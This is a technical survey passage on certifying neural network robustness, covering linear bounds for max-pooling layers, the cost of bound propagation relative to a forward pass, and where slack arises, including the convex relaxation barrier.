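A verifier that supports ReLUs but not pooling can use the identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). In the two-input example, x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 3], so the upper line for the ReLU is 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 1). Adding x₂ gives

0.75·x₁ + 0.25·x₂ + 0.75

which is CNN-Cert's upper plane. The two agree for any pair of inputs, as long as the limits on the difference come from the separate ranges. On the lower side, Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75 gives CNN-Cert's lower plane, and CROWN's slope of 1 gives x₁. More generally, CROWN's rule selects whichever input has the higher midpoint, so it reproduces the lower plane of MaxLin and Ti-Lin.

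The one real advantage of the rewriting is that the verifier can compute the limits on a − b by backward substitution, which keeps track of the dependence between a and b. For the pair s and s − 0.5, the difference is always 0.5, so the ReLU is always active and the result is exactly s. MaxLin uses their separate ranges and gets the upper bound 0.25·s + 0.75, which is 0.75 too high at s = 0.

But a 2 × 2 window needs three ReLUs in two rounds, because the verifier first compares the inputs in pairs and then compares the two winners. Relaxing the second round on top of the first adds slack. For four inputs in [−1, 1], each pair has the upper plane ½a + ½b + 1. Even with the correct range of [−1, 1] for both winners, the second round gives

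¼(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + 2

whose largest value is 3, compared with 2.5 for CNN-Cert and a true maximum of 1.

The verifier OSIP transforms pooling layers in this way. Xiao and colleagues report that Ti-Lin improves certified accuracy over this approach by up to 65.0 percentage points and runs up to 420.9 times as fast. They used their own version of the transformation because OSIP's code isn't public.

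### When a ReLU comes before the pooling

In most image networks, a pooling layer takes its inputs from an activation layer. The slack in the activation's bounds then combines with the slack in the pooling bounds, and minimising each separately may not minimise the total. Xiao and colleagues therefore compose the bounds for the two layers and measure the volume between the composed bounds over the pre-activations. They call a bound that minimises this volume "block-wise tightest" and claim that MaxLin's upper plane is one.

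The claim covers only the upper plane. It requires a ReLU directly before the pooling, and the chord, u(y − l)/(u − l), must be the only upper line on each unstable ReLU.

The printed proof for MaxLin's pooling plane has a gap. It evaluates the plane with every input at half its upper limit and sets the result equal to half the plane's value at the upper limits. The two are equal only if the plane has no offset, and MaxLin's plane has one.

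One can also check the claim by comparing midpoints. At the midpoint of [l, u], the chord of an unstable ReLU equals u/2, which is also the midpoint of the ReLU's output range [0, u]. Always-active and always-inactive neurons likewise map midpoint to midpoint. The midpoint of the pre-activation box therefore maps to the midpoint of the box that enters the pooling layer, so minimising the block's volume is the same problem as minimising the volume for the pooling alone. Both MaxLin and Ti-Lin solve this problem, with the same value.

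The tie depends on giving the pooling layer tight lower limits. A ReLU's output is never negative, but backward substitution with CROWN's lower slope of 1 gives the pre-activation limit l as its lower limit instead of 0. Take two ReLUs with pre-activations in [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. With lower limits of 0 on their outputs, MaxLin's plane is 0.5·x₁ + 1 and Ti-Lin's is x₁ + x₂, and both composed bounds equal 1.5 at the midpoint of the pre-activation ranges. With lower limits of −2 and −1, the planes become 0.25·x₁ + 1.5 and 0.75·x₁ + x₂ + 1.5. The composed bounds at the midpoint rise to 1.75 for MaxLin and 2.75 for Ti-Lin, so the looser limits weaken Ti-Lin's bound much more.

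This may explain an experiment in which Xiao and colleagues drew the limits for 2 × 2 windows at random between −10 and 10 and compared the average volumes. MaxLin had the smallest average volume of five methods, including Ti-Lin, when a ReLU came before the pooling. That ranking isn't possible if each pooling input has the limits max(0, l) and max(0, u). MaxLin also had the smallest average volume after a sigmoid, where the theorem doesn't apply.

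### How much does pooling cost in certified radius?

Boopathy and colleagues certified LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, with max-pooling and without it. The version without pooling applies the same convolutions to larger inputs. These are averages over ten images, with adaptive slopes for the ReLUs:

| Norm | Radius, pooling | Radius, no pooling | Attack distance, pooling | Attack distance, no pooling |
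|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.0120 | 0.0273 | 0.1705 | 0.1240 |
| ℓ2 | 0.0654 | 0.2051 | 5.1327 | 3.7831 |
| ℓ1 | 0.1794 | 0.6655 | 21.6101 | 22.2273 |

Under ℓ∞ and ℓ2, the network with pooling was harder to attack than the one without, but its certified radius was less than half as large. The ℓ∞ attack distance was about 14 times the certified radius with pooling and 4.5 times without. The pooled network's ℓ∞ radius was 0.0124 on 100 images, so the sample size doesn't explain why its radius is small.

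Two other results also suggest that the pooling relaxation is loose. Adaptive ReLU slopes increased the certified radius by 17 to 23% without pooling but by only 6% with it, as one would expect if most of the slack in the pooled network came from outside the ReLU bounds. Under ℓ2, the crude certificate from the global Lipschitz constant reached 0.0600 on the pooled network, almost as large as CNN-Cert's.

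Boopathy and colleagues suggest that such results could guide a search for more robust architectures. Using them this way is risky here, because the radius depends on the relaxation as well as the network. Xiao and colleagues later certified the same pooled LeNet with other planes and left everything else unchanged. The ℓ∞ radius was 0.0120 with CNN-Cert's planes, 0.0186 with Ti-Lin's and 0.0209 with MaxLin's, an increase of 74% from CNN-Cert to MaxLin.

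### MaxLin and Ti-Lin in experiments

The LeNet result belongs to a larger comparison on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues put MaxLin's planes into the code of CNN-Cert and, separately, into ERAN, a toolkit that contains DeepPoly. Only the pooling bounds differed between the methods. Their headline figures are the largest gains in average certified radius, which come from a few favourable cases, so the table also gives the median over all the settings they list:

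| MaxLin compared with | Settings | Smallest gain | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Cert | 45 | 36.11% | 59% | 110.60% |
| Ti-Lin | 45 | 2.05% | 15% | 49.26% |
| DeepPoly | 11 | 14.07% | 24% | 62.17% |
| 3DCertify | 11 | −1.43% | 3% | 39.94% |

MaxLin's gain over CNN-Cert is large everywhere. Its gain over 3DCertify is small except on one MNIST network, which also produced the largest gain over DeepPoly. Without that network, MaxLin's largest gain over 3DCertify is 6.13%. Its main advantage over 3DCertify is speed, since it ran up to 5.13 times as fast. Nearly all the averages cover ten images, so differences of a few per cent might not hold on a larger sample.

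The 2025 paper on Ti-Lin mostly measures certified accuracy, the share of tested inputs that a method can certify at a fixed ε. Its comparison inside DeepPoly includes these results:

| Network | DeepPoly | 3DCertify | Ti-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 79.8% | 86.2% | 89.4% |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 38.4% | 70.7% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 13.8% | 34.5% | 37.9% |
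| PointNet, 64 points | 28.1% | 28.1% | 29.7% |

The eight-layer MNIST network shows the largest improvements, 39.4 percentage points over DeepPoly and 7.1 over 3DCertify. Across all 18 networks, the median improvements are about 4 and 2 points, respectively. The abstract's figure of up to 78.6% comes from a separate comparison with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases.

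PointNet classifies an object from a set of points on its surface. Its pooling layer takes the maximum over all the points, so a window can have 64 or 256 inputs instead of four. In the MaxLin experiments on 64 points, DeepPoly certified 32.56% of the objects, Ti-Lin 36.05%, 3DCertify 40.70% and MaxLin 47.67%. With 256 points, no method certified more than 4.49%. Ti-Lin and 3DCertify rank in the opposite order in the table above, where they differ by a single object out of 64, so it is unclear from these results which of the two is better.

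MaxLin outperformed Ti-Lin in all 45 settings of the 2024 comparison, but Xiao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Ti-Lin outperforms MaxLin by up to 28.6%. The reversal comes from branch and bound. When a verifier splits an unstable ReLU into active and inactive cases, the linear bounds on the ReLU are exact in each case, and MaxLin's block-wise argument no longer applies. In one example, MaxLin's bound was tighter before splitting, but Ti-Lin's was tighter after several rounds.

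Volume doesn't explain this, because the two planes also tie on volume when the ReLUs are exact. A more likely explanation is that Ti-Lin's plane usually depends on two inputs while MaxLin's depends on one. The second input lets more terms cancel later, but it also adds more slack from loose ReLU bounds. A hybrid method therefore uses MaxLin's plane where some ReLU in the window is relaxed and Ti-Lin's where all are exact.

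### Several planes at once, and a dual network for pooling

A linear programming solver can impose several upper planes together, as it can with the lower lines of a ReLU, but closed-form substitution must pick one. In the two-input example, a solver using both upper faces of the hull would get the exact upper limits of 2 on max(x₁, x₂) and 1 on max(x₁, x₂) − x₁ − x₂. Either plane alone gives the exact limit for only one of these.

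Multi-neuron relaxations constrain the outputs of several nonlinear operations jointly. PRIMA, published in 2022, does this by approximating convex hulls, and it covers max-pooling as well as ordinary activations. However, Xiao and colleagues note that such relaxations can need exponentially many constraints in the worst case.

Joint constraints on the ReLUs don't make up for a poor linear bound on the pooling layer. Xiao and colleagues compared MaxLin, with simple linear bounds on the ReLUs, to ERAN, with multi-neuron constraints, on a CIFAR-10 network with pooling. MaxLin's certified accuracy was up to 3.0% higher, and it ran up to 23.8 times as fast. When they added the multi-neuron ReLU constraints to MaxLin, its advantage in certified accuracy grew to as much as 6.1%. These results come from 100 images and one network.

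*CAPM* (Bai and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, extending Wong and Kolter's dual network to networks with max-pooling. In favourable settings, it verified 98%, compared with 76% for PRIMA, 73% for DeepPoly and 8% for DeepZ. It was also up to 40 times as fast as PRIMA and 20 times as fast as DeepPoly. All three of these methods are older than MaxLin and Ti-Lin, and DeepPoly's constant upper bound is easy to improve on, so the figures don't show how CAPM compares with the newer planes.

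## How does the cost compare with a forward pass?

On the smallest network in Boopathy and colleagues' main comparison, testing a single value of ε with CNN-Cert takes about as many multiplications as 62 forward passes, and the ratio grows with depth. They write that CNN-Cert "has a similar cost to forward-propagation", but in operation counts this is true only of the last step, which bounds a class score once the limits on all hidden neurons are known. Finding those limits takes far more work. They are contrasting CNN-Cert with exact methods such as Reluplex, which is fair because CNN-Cert runs in polynomial time.

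### One class score

The figure of 62 isn't in the paper, but it follows from the layer sizes. The network is the four-layer one with 8,680 hidden neurons described earlier. Its hidden layers have 3,380, 2,880 and 2,420 neurons, and a fully connected layer computes the ten class scores. A first-layer neuron reads nine pixels, and a neuron in the next two layers reads 45 values. The forward pass therefore takes

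30,420 + 129,600 + 108,900 + 24,200 = 293,120

multiplications, listed from the first layer to the last.

To compute an upper bound on one class score, backward substitution starts with that score's 2,420 weights. It then multiplies coefficients by the weights of the third, second and first convolutions, using each connection once, as the forward pass does. This takes 108,900 + 129,600 + 30,420 = 268,920 multiplications, slightly fewer than a forward pass. These counts exclude the one multiplication per neuron needed to scale by the slopes of the lines. A lower bound takes the same number of multiplications again.

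The procedure closely resembles backpropagation, which computes gradients during training. If no neuron is unstable, the final coefficients are exactly the gradient of the score with respect to the image.

### Thousands of hidden neurons

The lines around each activation require limits l and u, which CNN-Cert computes by substituting backwards from every hidden neuron. A neuron in the third hidden layer starts with 45 coefficients on the second layer. Multiplying each by 45 weights takes 2,025 multiplications and leaves 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 coefficients on the first layer. Multiplying each of those by nine weights takes another 1,125. Computing one limit for one neuron therefore takes 3,150 multiplications in the third hidden layer, compared with 405 in the second.

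The intermediate bounds take 17.6 million multiplications over both layers and both limits. The two class scores that the method compares at the end add 0.5 million, which brings the total to 18.1 million, or 62 forward passes. The intermediate bounds account for about 97% of this. The bisection search repeats the whole calculation for each trial ε, so 15 steps take about as many multiplications as 930 forward passes.

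Boopathy and colleagues also certified an eight-layer version of this network. By the same count, its bounds take 379 million multiplications for one ε, about as many as 700 forward passes. Doubling the depth increases the number of multiplications for the bounds by a factor of 21, while the number for a forward pass less than doubles.

### The formulas for a general network

In a network of m convolutional layers with k × k kernels, n filters per layer, r × r feature maps and a stride of 1, each layer has r²n neurons. Each neuron takes k²n multiplications, so a forward pass takes m·r²k²n² multiplications.

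After j substitutions, the composed kernel for one neuron's bounds has a side of about jk, so it has j²k²n coefficients. The next substitution multiplies each coefficient by k²n weights, which takes j²k⁴n² multiplications for that neuron and r²j²k⁴n³ for the whole layer. Summing over the substitutions and then over the layers adds two more factors of m, so the total is of order r²m⁴k⁴n³.

Boopathy and colleagues instead state O(r²m⁶k⁴n³), without a derivation. They give O(r⁶m²n³) for the equivalent fully connected network, where every substitution multiplies two full matrices with r²n rows and columns. With m = 4, k = 3, n = 5 and r = 28, and all constant factors ignored, the four formulas give:

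| Computation | Order of cost | Multiplications | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | m·r²k²n² | 0.7 million | 1 |
| Bounds, direct count | r²m⁴k⁴n³ | 2.0 billion | 2,880 |
| Bounds, as stated in the paper | r²m⁶k⁴n³ | 32.5 billion | 46,080 |
| Bounds, full matrices | r⁶m²n³ | 964 billion | 1.4 million |

The direct count is again not a published figure. Strictly, the two formulas for CNN-Cert don't conflict, because O(·) gives only an upper bound on growth. But one kind of loop would produce exactly m⁶. It would go through every pair of positions, one from the new, larger kernel and one from the old kernel, and check whether the filter connects them. Both kernels have a side of about jk, so there are about j⁴k⁴ pairs, most of them too far apart for a 3 × 3 filter to connect. A program that visits only the connected pairs would visit about j²k⁴ pairs.

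The formulas show how the amount of computation grows, but they greatly overstate it. The direct formula gives 2,880 forward passes, while the exact count is 62. The exact count is lower because summing over layers introduces a factor of about 1/12, three-wide kernels compose to a side of 2j + 1 rather than 3j, the image has only one channel, and the last layer has few outputs.

### When the composed kernel fills the map

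According to the stated formula, CNN-Cert's advantage over using full matrices is a factor of (r/mk)⁴, which is about 30 in the example. This factor falls to 1.2 with nine layers, and the advantage disappears when mk reaches r because the composed kernels are then as large as the maps.

The direct count is more favourable to CNN-Cert, which still has an advantage of (r/k)² at mk = r, or about 87 for 3 × 3 filters on a 28 × 28 map. Even if a neuron depends on the whole map, the next substitution multiplies each of its coefficients by only k²n weights, whereas a full matrix also multiplies by all the zeros.

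A sparse matrix, which stores only the nonzero entries, also avoids these zeros. A method that keeps the weights in sparse matrices and the coefficients in full ones takes about r⁴k²n³ multiplications per substitution. CNN-Cert takes fewer by a factor of (r/jk)² at the j-th substitution, and this factor falls to 1 in later substitutions. So on deep networks with small images, the convolution form saves little over ordinary sparse algebra.

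### The running times of 2018

Boopathy and colleagues timed their programs on a server CPU, averaging over ten images. For ℓ∞ and adaptive slopes, the main results were:

| Network | Hidden neurons | CNN-Cert | Fast-Lin, full matrices | Speed-up over sparse Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers, 5 filters | 8,680 | 2.33 s | 9.03 s | 1.9 |
| MNIST, 5 layers, 5 filters | 10,680 | 4.96 s | 16.89 s | 1.4 |
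| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 5 filters | 19,100 | 15.11 s | 78.04 s | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, 10 filters | 29,360 | 20.87 s | 169.29 s | 1.5 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 20 filters | 34,720 | 17.27 s | 173.43 s | 2.0 |

A method that solves the dual of a linear program took 853 seconds on the smallest of these networks, 366 times as long as CNN-Cert, and gave a slightly smaller ℓ∞ radius. Boopathy and colleagues list it as computationally infeasible for the larger networks in the table.

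CNN-Cert's largest speed-up over Fast-Lin is 17.2 times, on a three-layer network that it certified in 0.26 seconds. The speed-ups are smaller than the operation counts suggest. On the four-layer network with five filters, computing the bounds on the hidden layers with full matrices takes about 37.6 billion multiplications at one ε, roughly 2,100 times as many as CNN-Cert needs, yet Fast-Lin took only about four times as long under ℓ∞. This is probably because numerical libraries multiply full matrices very efficiently, while loops over small kernels spend much of their time on work other than multiplication.

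The times are also noisy. For the same network, CNN-Cert took 2.33 seconds under ℓ∞ but 0.88 under ℓ2, although the norm affects only the final concretisation. Elsewhere in the paper its ℓ∞ time is 1.66 or 1.27 seconds, and 0.98 on a run of 100 images, so a speed-up of 3.9 could as easily have been 9.

These times almost certainly cover the whole search for a radius, though the instructions that Boopathy and colleagues published with their code don't explicitly say so. The instructions specify 15 steps of binary search, and the function that returns the average radius also returns the average running time. If the times include all 15 steps, checking a single ε takes about 0.16 seconds on the smallest network in the table. Fast-Lin may use fewer than 15 steps, in which case the comparison slightly understates CNN-Cert's advantage per step.

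Whether the program uses an m⁴ or an m⁶ loop can't be determined from these times. With five filters and the ℓ2 norm, going from four layers to eight raised the time from 0.88 to 14.14 seconds, a factor of 16. Growth as m⁴ would give a factor of 16, and growth as m⁶ would give 64. But the maps in these networks shrink from layer to layer, so the time for an m⁶ loop would also grow by less than a factor of 64.

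### Where sparse matrices were faster

The appendix has larger networks, and on some of them CNN-Cert lost to the sparse version of Fast-Lin that Boopathy and colleagues had written themselves. All the networks below have 20 filters per layer. The receptive field of the last hidden layer follows from the number of 3 × 3 convolutions, and the times are for ℓ∞:

| Network | Hidden neurons | Receptive field | Share of the image | CNN-Cert | Speed-up over sparse Fast-Lin |
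|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 34,720 | 7 × 7 | 6% | 17 s | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 58,720 | 9 × 9 | 8% | 99 s | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 76,400 | 13 × 13 | 17% | 432 s | 0.7 |
| MNIST, 8 layers | 58,240 | 15 × 15 | 29% | 422 s | 0.6 |

A speed-up of 0.6 means CNN-Cert took about 1.7 times as long. The paper's main text attributes the shrinking speed-up to network size, but depth fits the numbers better. CNN-Cert was faster on the five-layer CIFAR-10 network and much slower on the eight-layer MNIST network, although the two have almost the same number of neurons. The speed-up falls steadily as the receptive field covers more of the image.

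Part of the slowdown comes from using adaptive slopes, which require CNN-Cert to carry two coefficient tensors where Fast-Lin carries one. With these slopes, CNN-Cert certified an ℓ∞ radius 31% larger than Fast-Lin's on the eight-layer network. Sparse storage can also increase the running time. On a two-layer network, the sparse version took about twice as long as the one with full matrices, presumably because of the bookkeeping.

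Boopathy and colleagues report that CNN-Cert was 2.5 to 11.4 times as fast as CROWN. The low end comes from ReLU with parallel lines, where the CROWN times are, oddly, identical to the Fast-Lin times for the same network in another table. With adaptive slopes, where the two programs have to do comparable work, CROWN took 208 seconds under ℓ∞ and CNN-Cert took 18. CNN-Cert also took 18 seconds with parallel lines, so its program apparently makes no use of the coefficients that parallel lines share. With the smooth activations sigmoid, tanh and arctan, CNN-Cert took only slightly longer, between 19 and 20 seconds.

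The method soon becomes slow as networks get wider. A seven-layer MNIST network with max-pooling and up to 64 filters took 192 seconds per image. A seven-layer network for Tiny ImageNet took 5,492 seconds per image, about an hour and a half, to certify an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0003. If that time covers 15 steps, each took about six minutes, far longer than the small fraction of a second that a forward pass takes on such a network.

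### Storing only what each neuron depends on

Later verifiers use the same substitution but organise the computation differently, and memory is often the first limit. A layer with 32 × 32 positions and 64 channels has 65,536 neurons. A full matrix of coefficients from this layer to an earlier one of the same size has 4.3 billion entries, which take about 17 gigabytes at four bytes each, and adaptive slopes need two such matrices. If each neuron depends on only a 5 × 5 patch of the earlier layer, it needs 1,600 coefficients, and each matrix takes about 0.4 gigabytes.

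The library auto_LiRPA, by Xu and colleagues, has a "patches" mode that stores coefficients this way, with one small patch per neuron and a rule for its position. With 3 × 3 filters and a stride of 1, each substitution adds two to the patch's side length. A 9 × 9 patch needs 1.4 gigabytes in the example. Once a patch covers the entire map, it saves no memory and a full matrix is simpler.

GPUPoly, the verifier by Müller and colleagues, does the same bookkeeping with dependence sets. A neuron's dependence set is the set of neurons in an earlier layer that can affect it. In a convolutional network this set is a rectangular block, so its corner and side lengths describe it completely. The program can then treat the coefficients as many small dense matrices of equal size, which suits a GPU. A general sparse matrix would also have to store the position of every entry, and a GPU loses much of its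 speed when it reads entries from scattered positions.

None of this reduces the number of multiplications needed below the direct count, because CNN-Cert's coefficient tensor already has the shape of a patch. The gain over the 2018 program comes from computing thousands of these small products at once. A verifier that runs short of memory can process a layer's neurons in batches.

### Skipping neurons that are already stable

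The lines around a stable ReLU are exact, whatever the values of l and u. So if a quickly computed bound shows that a neuron's range doesn't straddle zero, the verifier can skip the slower substitution for that neuron without loosening the lines. If nine in ten neurons are stable and the quick bound detects them, the main computation for that layer falls by a factor of ten.

The quick bound might be one step of interval propagation from the previous layer, whose bounds the method has already computed. A verifier that concretises after every substitution can also stop as soon as a neuron's sign is certain. The saving depends heavily on the network and on ε. Few neurons are unstable in a small ball, but most may be in a large one, and then the quick bound adds to the total computation.

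The shortcut is specific to ReLU. The bounding lines for a sigmoid and the bounding planes for a max-pooling window always depend on l and u, so stopping at the first limit that determines the sign would loosen them.

### Interval and forward-mode limits

Computing all the intermediate bounds by interval propagation and using backward substitution only for the output saves even more computation. Interval propagation takes about two forward passes. The scores of the predicted class and one competitor take two more, for a total of about four, which can reasonably be called similar to a forward pass. However, the intermediate bounds are looser, and they can be much looser in deep networks that were not trained to have narrow ranges.

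Forward propagation of linear functions requires an amount of computation between the two. It never returns to earlier layers, but it must store a coefficient for every input value at each neuron, so for d inputs, each bound takes about as much work as d forward passes. The work in backward substitution grows instead with the number of neurons that need limits.

Whether forward or backward mode needs less computation depends on the shape of the network. Weng and colleagues note that the aircraft collision-avoidance networks mentioned earlier have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. On these networks, forward mode takes about as much computation as ten forward passes, while backward mode has to start from each hidden neuron. For a 784-pixel image, forward mode with full coefficient vectors is impractical. On the four-layer network from the start of this comparison, it would take 187 million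 multiplications for one set of limits, compared with 8.8 million for backward mode.

A hidden neuron depends only on the pixels in its receptive field, not on all 784, and storing coefficients for those pixels alone brings the forward count down to 3.9 million, less than half the backward count. With eight layers, the counts are 29 million forward and 189 million backward. The forward count is lower because forward mode reuses the previous layer's functions, so its count grows as m³, and because a grey image has one channel while the hidden layers have five. However, forward mode gives looser bounds because it misses cancellations that backward substitution would find.

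Fast-Lin's parallel lines allow some of the same reuse within a backward method. This may partly explain how Weng and colleagues, using full matrices, could handle networks of up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on a single CPU core. They report that their method is 33 to 14,000 times faster than methods based on linear programming.

### One extra pass in training

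The amount of computation matters more in certified training than in one-off verification, because training needs a bound for every image at every step. *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2021) estimates that training with convex outer bounds, the family that includes Fast-Lin, takes more than 100 times as much computation as ordinary training. Interval propagation adds two forward passes, for a total of three times the computation of ordinary training. CROWN-IBP, which takes interval limits for the hidden neurons and substitutes backwards from the output, is nine times slower than interval propagation. A factor of nine is plausible for a task with ten classes, because each of the nine comparisons with the correct class needs its own coefficients.

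SingleProp adds only one forward pass. It approximates the range of each neuron as [z − v, z + v], where z is the neuron's value for the unperturbed image. Ordinary training computes z anyway, so only the half-width v needs an extra pass. At the input, v is ε for every pixel. With Fast-Lin's lines, the half-width at the next layer is

v_next = |W|·(αv + g/2)

where α = u/(u − l) is the slope and g = −ul/(u − l) is the gap between the two lines, with l = z − v and u = z + v. For a stable neuron g is 0 and α is 0 or 1.

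The formula is an approximation, not a sound bound. For example, suppose y = ReLU(x), where x is in [−1, 1] and has an unperturbed value of 0. Then α and g are both ½, so v_next is 0.75 and SingleProp's range for y is [−0.75, 0.75], but the true output reaches 1. Fast-Lin's range is [−0.5, 1], which has the same width but is centred on 0.25. SingleProp saves a pass by assuming that the centre stays at the unperturbed value.

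Boopathy and colleagues defend the assumption with measurements in which the two centres differed by only about 10⁻⁷, probably because few of the neurons were unstable. The approximation affects only the training loss, and certifying the finished network still requires a sound verifier. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training with SingleProp was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as with interval propagation and needed 1.5 times less memory. Certified accuracy was slightly lower with SingleProp, but it was higher when Fast-Lin did the verification.

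### Times in 2026

Computing limits neuron by neuron is still standard. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that tunes the lower slopes by gradient ascent, in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. As they define it, α-CROWN calls the bounding procedure twice for every hidden neuron, once for each limit. They note that bound propagation now scales to networks with millions of neurons, whereas the largest network in CNN-Cert's pure convolutional tests had 76,400.

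On 14 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ2, α-CROWN took between 1.38 and 11.08 seconds per image on average. Those times are similar to CNN-Cert's on small networks, although the computations differ. Chiu and colleagues test one fixed radius per network, so they need no bisection, but tuning the slopes requires repeating the substitution many times.

Chiu and colleagues' own method adds constraints that describe how neurons vary together. Written in full, these would need a matrix with a row and a column for every neuron of the previous layer. But two of those neurons interact only if they share a convolution window, so for a k × k filter each neuron interacts with at most a (2k − 1) × (2k − 1) patch, which is 5 × 5 for the usual 3 × 3 filter. Their GPU program lists only these local interactions. Without branch and bound, the method took 1.81 to 24.57 seconds per image on the same networks.

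## How loose are the closed-form bounds, and where is the slack created?

CNN-Cert certified a bit less than half of the exact minimum distortion on the one network where Boopathy and colleagues could compute it. The exact value is unknown for their larger MNIST networks, where the certified ℓ∞ radius falls from about a third of the attack distance to less than a tenth as the networks get deeper and wider. Part of this slack comes from the choice of bounding lines, but most of it seems to come from relaxing each neuron separately.

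### Certified radii against exact distances and attacks

On the small network with 20 nodes, the exact ℓ∞ distance is 2.2 times the certified one (0.0830 against 0.0371). The distance found by the best attack is within about 5% of the exact distance, so it is a good approximation on this network.

For the convolutional networks, Boopathy and colleagues have only attacks to compare with. These are averages over ten random test images and target classes on MNIST, with adaptive slopes:

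| Network | Certified, ℓ∞ | Attack, ℓ∞ | Ratio, ℓ∞ | Ratio, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 5 filters | 0.0416 | 0.1145 | 2.8 | 17 |
| 4 layers, 5 filters | 0.0491 | 0.1488 | 3.0 | 18 |
| 6 layers, 5 filters | 0.0244 | 0.1394 | 5.7 | 30 |
| 8 layers, 5 filters | 0.0237 | 0.1641 | 6.9 | 34 |
| 8 layers, 20 filters | 0.0147 | 0.1706 | 11.6 | 49 |

The ratio is an upper limit on how loose the certificate is. The true minimum distortion lies between the certified distance and the distance the attack found, so for the last network the certificate could be too small by a factor of 11.6, or by much less if the attack missed a nearer misclassified image. The attack may work less well on a network with 58,240 nodes than on one with 20, but it would have to get much worse to explain the whole trend.

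Ten images is a small sample. The four-layer network gave the same ratio on 100 images, but Boopathy and colleagues report no such check for the two-layer and eight-layer networks.

### Slack from lines, boxes and slopes

Unstable ReLUs are the most obvious source of slack. Each one adds the gap between its upper and lower lines, multiplied by the absolute value of its composed coefficient. In Fast-Lin, this gap is −ul/(u − l). In *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, Tang (2022) uses these weighted gaps to limit the error of the whole bound, and concludes that tightness can depend heavily on the trained network. The weights after an unstable neuron scale its gap, so larger weights add more slack.

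The bounds can be loose even with exact ranges and the best possible lines, because the relaxation treats the neurons of a layer as if they could vary independently within a box. In the earlier three-input example, ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) with y₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₂ − x₃, the ranges are exact and the lines are the best possible, but the bound is 3 and the true maximum is 2. The lines have to hold for every pair (y₁, y₂) in a square, including (2, 2), although y₁ + y₂ = x₁ − x₃ can never exceed 2.

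CROWN's rule for choosing the lower slope adds more slack because it ignores the later layers. One can estimate this slack by comparing CNN-Cert with the linear-programming method that Boopathy and colleagues also ran, since the solver in effect finds the best lower lines. On the 20-node network, linear programming raised the ℓ∞ radius from 0.0371 to 0.0372, so the rule added almost no slack there. Under ℓ2, it raised the radius from 0.7892 to 0.9312.

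On the four-layer convolutional network, however, the solver-based radius was 0.0456, below CNN-Cert's 0.0491. If both methods start from the same intermediate bounds, an optimal solution is at least as tight as any closed-form one. The most likely explanation is therefore that the linear program started from looser intermediate bounds, and that this mattered more than optimising the final step.

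### How the slack grows with depth and radius

Errors in intermediate bounds compound across layers, because a wider range [l, u] gives a wider gap between the lines, which widens the ranges in the next layer. A wider range can also make a stable neuron appear unstable. If a neuron's true range is [0.5, 2.5] but the computed range is [−0.5, 3.5], the gap is 0.44, when the true range would give no gap.

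Nesting the three-input example shows the compounding numerically. If we subtract 1 from its output, the result t has a true range of [−1, 1], the same as each input's. We then take three copies with separate inputs and feed their results t₁, t₂ and t₃ into another network of the same form. The true maximum of the nested network is again 2.

With lower slopes of 0, the verifier finds that each t lies in [−1, 2]. The differences t₁ − t₂ and t₂ − t₃ then appear to lie in [−3, 3], and the upper lines give

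output ≤ ½(t₁ − t₃) + 3

whose largest value is 4.5. If someone gave the verifier the exact range [−2, 2] for the two differences, the offset would be 2 and the bound 3.5. So of the total excess of 2.5, loose intermediate bounds account for 1. A third level raises the bound to 6.75, and each further level multiplies it by 1.5, while the truth stays at 2. Real networks need not be this bad, since their weights can damp the errors, but nothing in ordinary training makes them do so.

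The radius has a similar effect. Suppose the pre-activations at the given image are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each can move by up to r within the ball, with r below 1. Then a fraction r of the neurons is unstable, and the average gap among those is r/3. The average gap over all neurons is therefore r²/3, so doubling r quadruples the slack, while the true change in the output roughly doubles. Once every neuron is unstable, the slack grows only roughly linearly. In deeper layers r itself grows faster than ε, for the reasons above.

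In *Affine-Image Propagation*, Chiu and colleagues plotted lower bounds on the class margin against the ℓ2 radius, averaged over 20 images and all nine wrong classes. The compared methods gave similar bounds at small radii, but at larger radii α-CROWN's bounds fell much faster than those of their own method, even though α-CROWN already tunes the lower slopes.

### The convex relaxation barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that there is a limit to how much of this slack a better choice of lines, or a solver, can remove. The limit applies to all methods that relax each nonlinear layer separately, enclosing it between a convex function below and a concave function above. For an unstable ReLU, the tightest such enclosure is the triangle formed by the lines 0 and y and the chord. Given the same intermediate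 bounds, no method of this type can give a tighter bound than the optimum of the problem that uses the triangle at every unstable ReLU. Fast-Lin, CROWN and CNN-Cert all use a single line on each side, so at best they can match this optimum.

The dual of the original, non-convex verification problem also gives no tighter bound than the tightest layer-wise relaxation, even though no activation is relaxed before taking the dual. Salman and colleagues proved that the two optimal values are equal. The result covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling with non-overlapping windows, among others.

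In the three-input example the barrier is at 3. The intermediate bounds are exact and the upper bound depends only on the chords, so no method in this class can get below 3 by changing the solver, dual or slopes.

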